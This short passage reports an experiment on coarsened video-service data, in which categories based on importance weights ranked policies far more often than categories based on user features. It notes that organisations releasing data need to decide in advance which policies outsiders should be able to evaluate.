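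Another experiment compared ways of adding detail to coarse data from a video service, with at most 64 categories per original record. Categories based on the importance weights were enough to determine which of two policies was better in 57% of comparisons, compared with only about 4% to 5% for categories based on general user features. Before removing anything from data it plans to release, an organisation should therefore decide which policies outsiders need to evaluate. Evaluating a later policy that depends on a different detail may require a new release.
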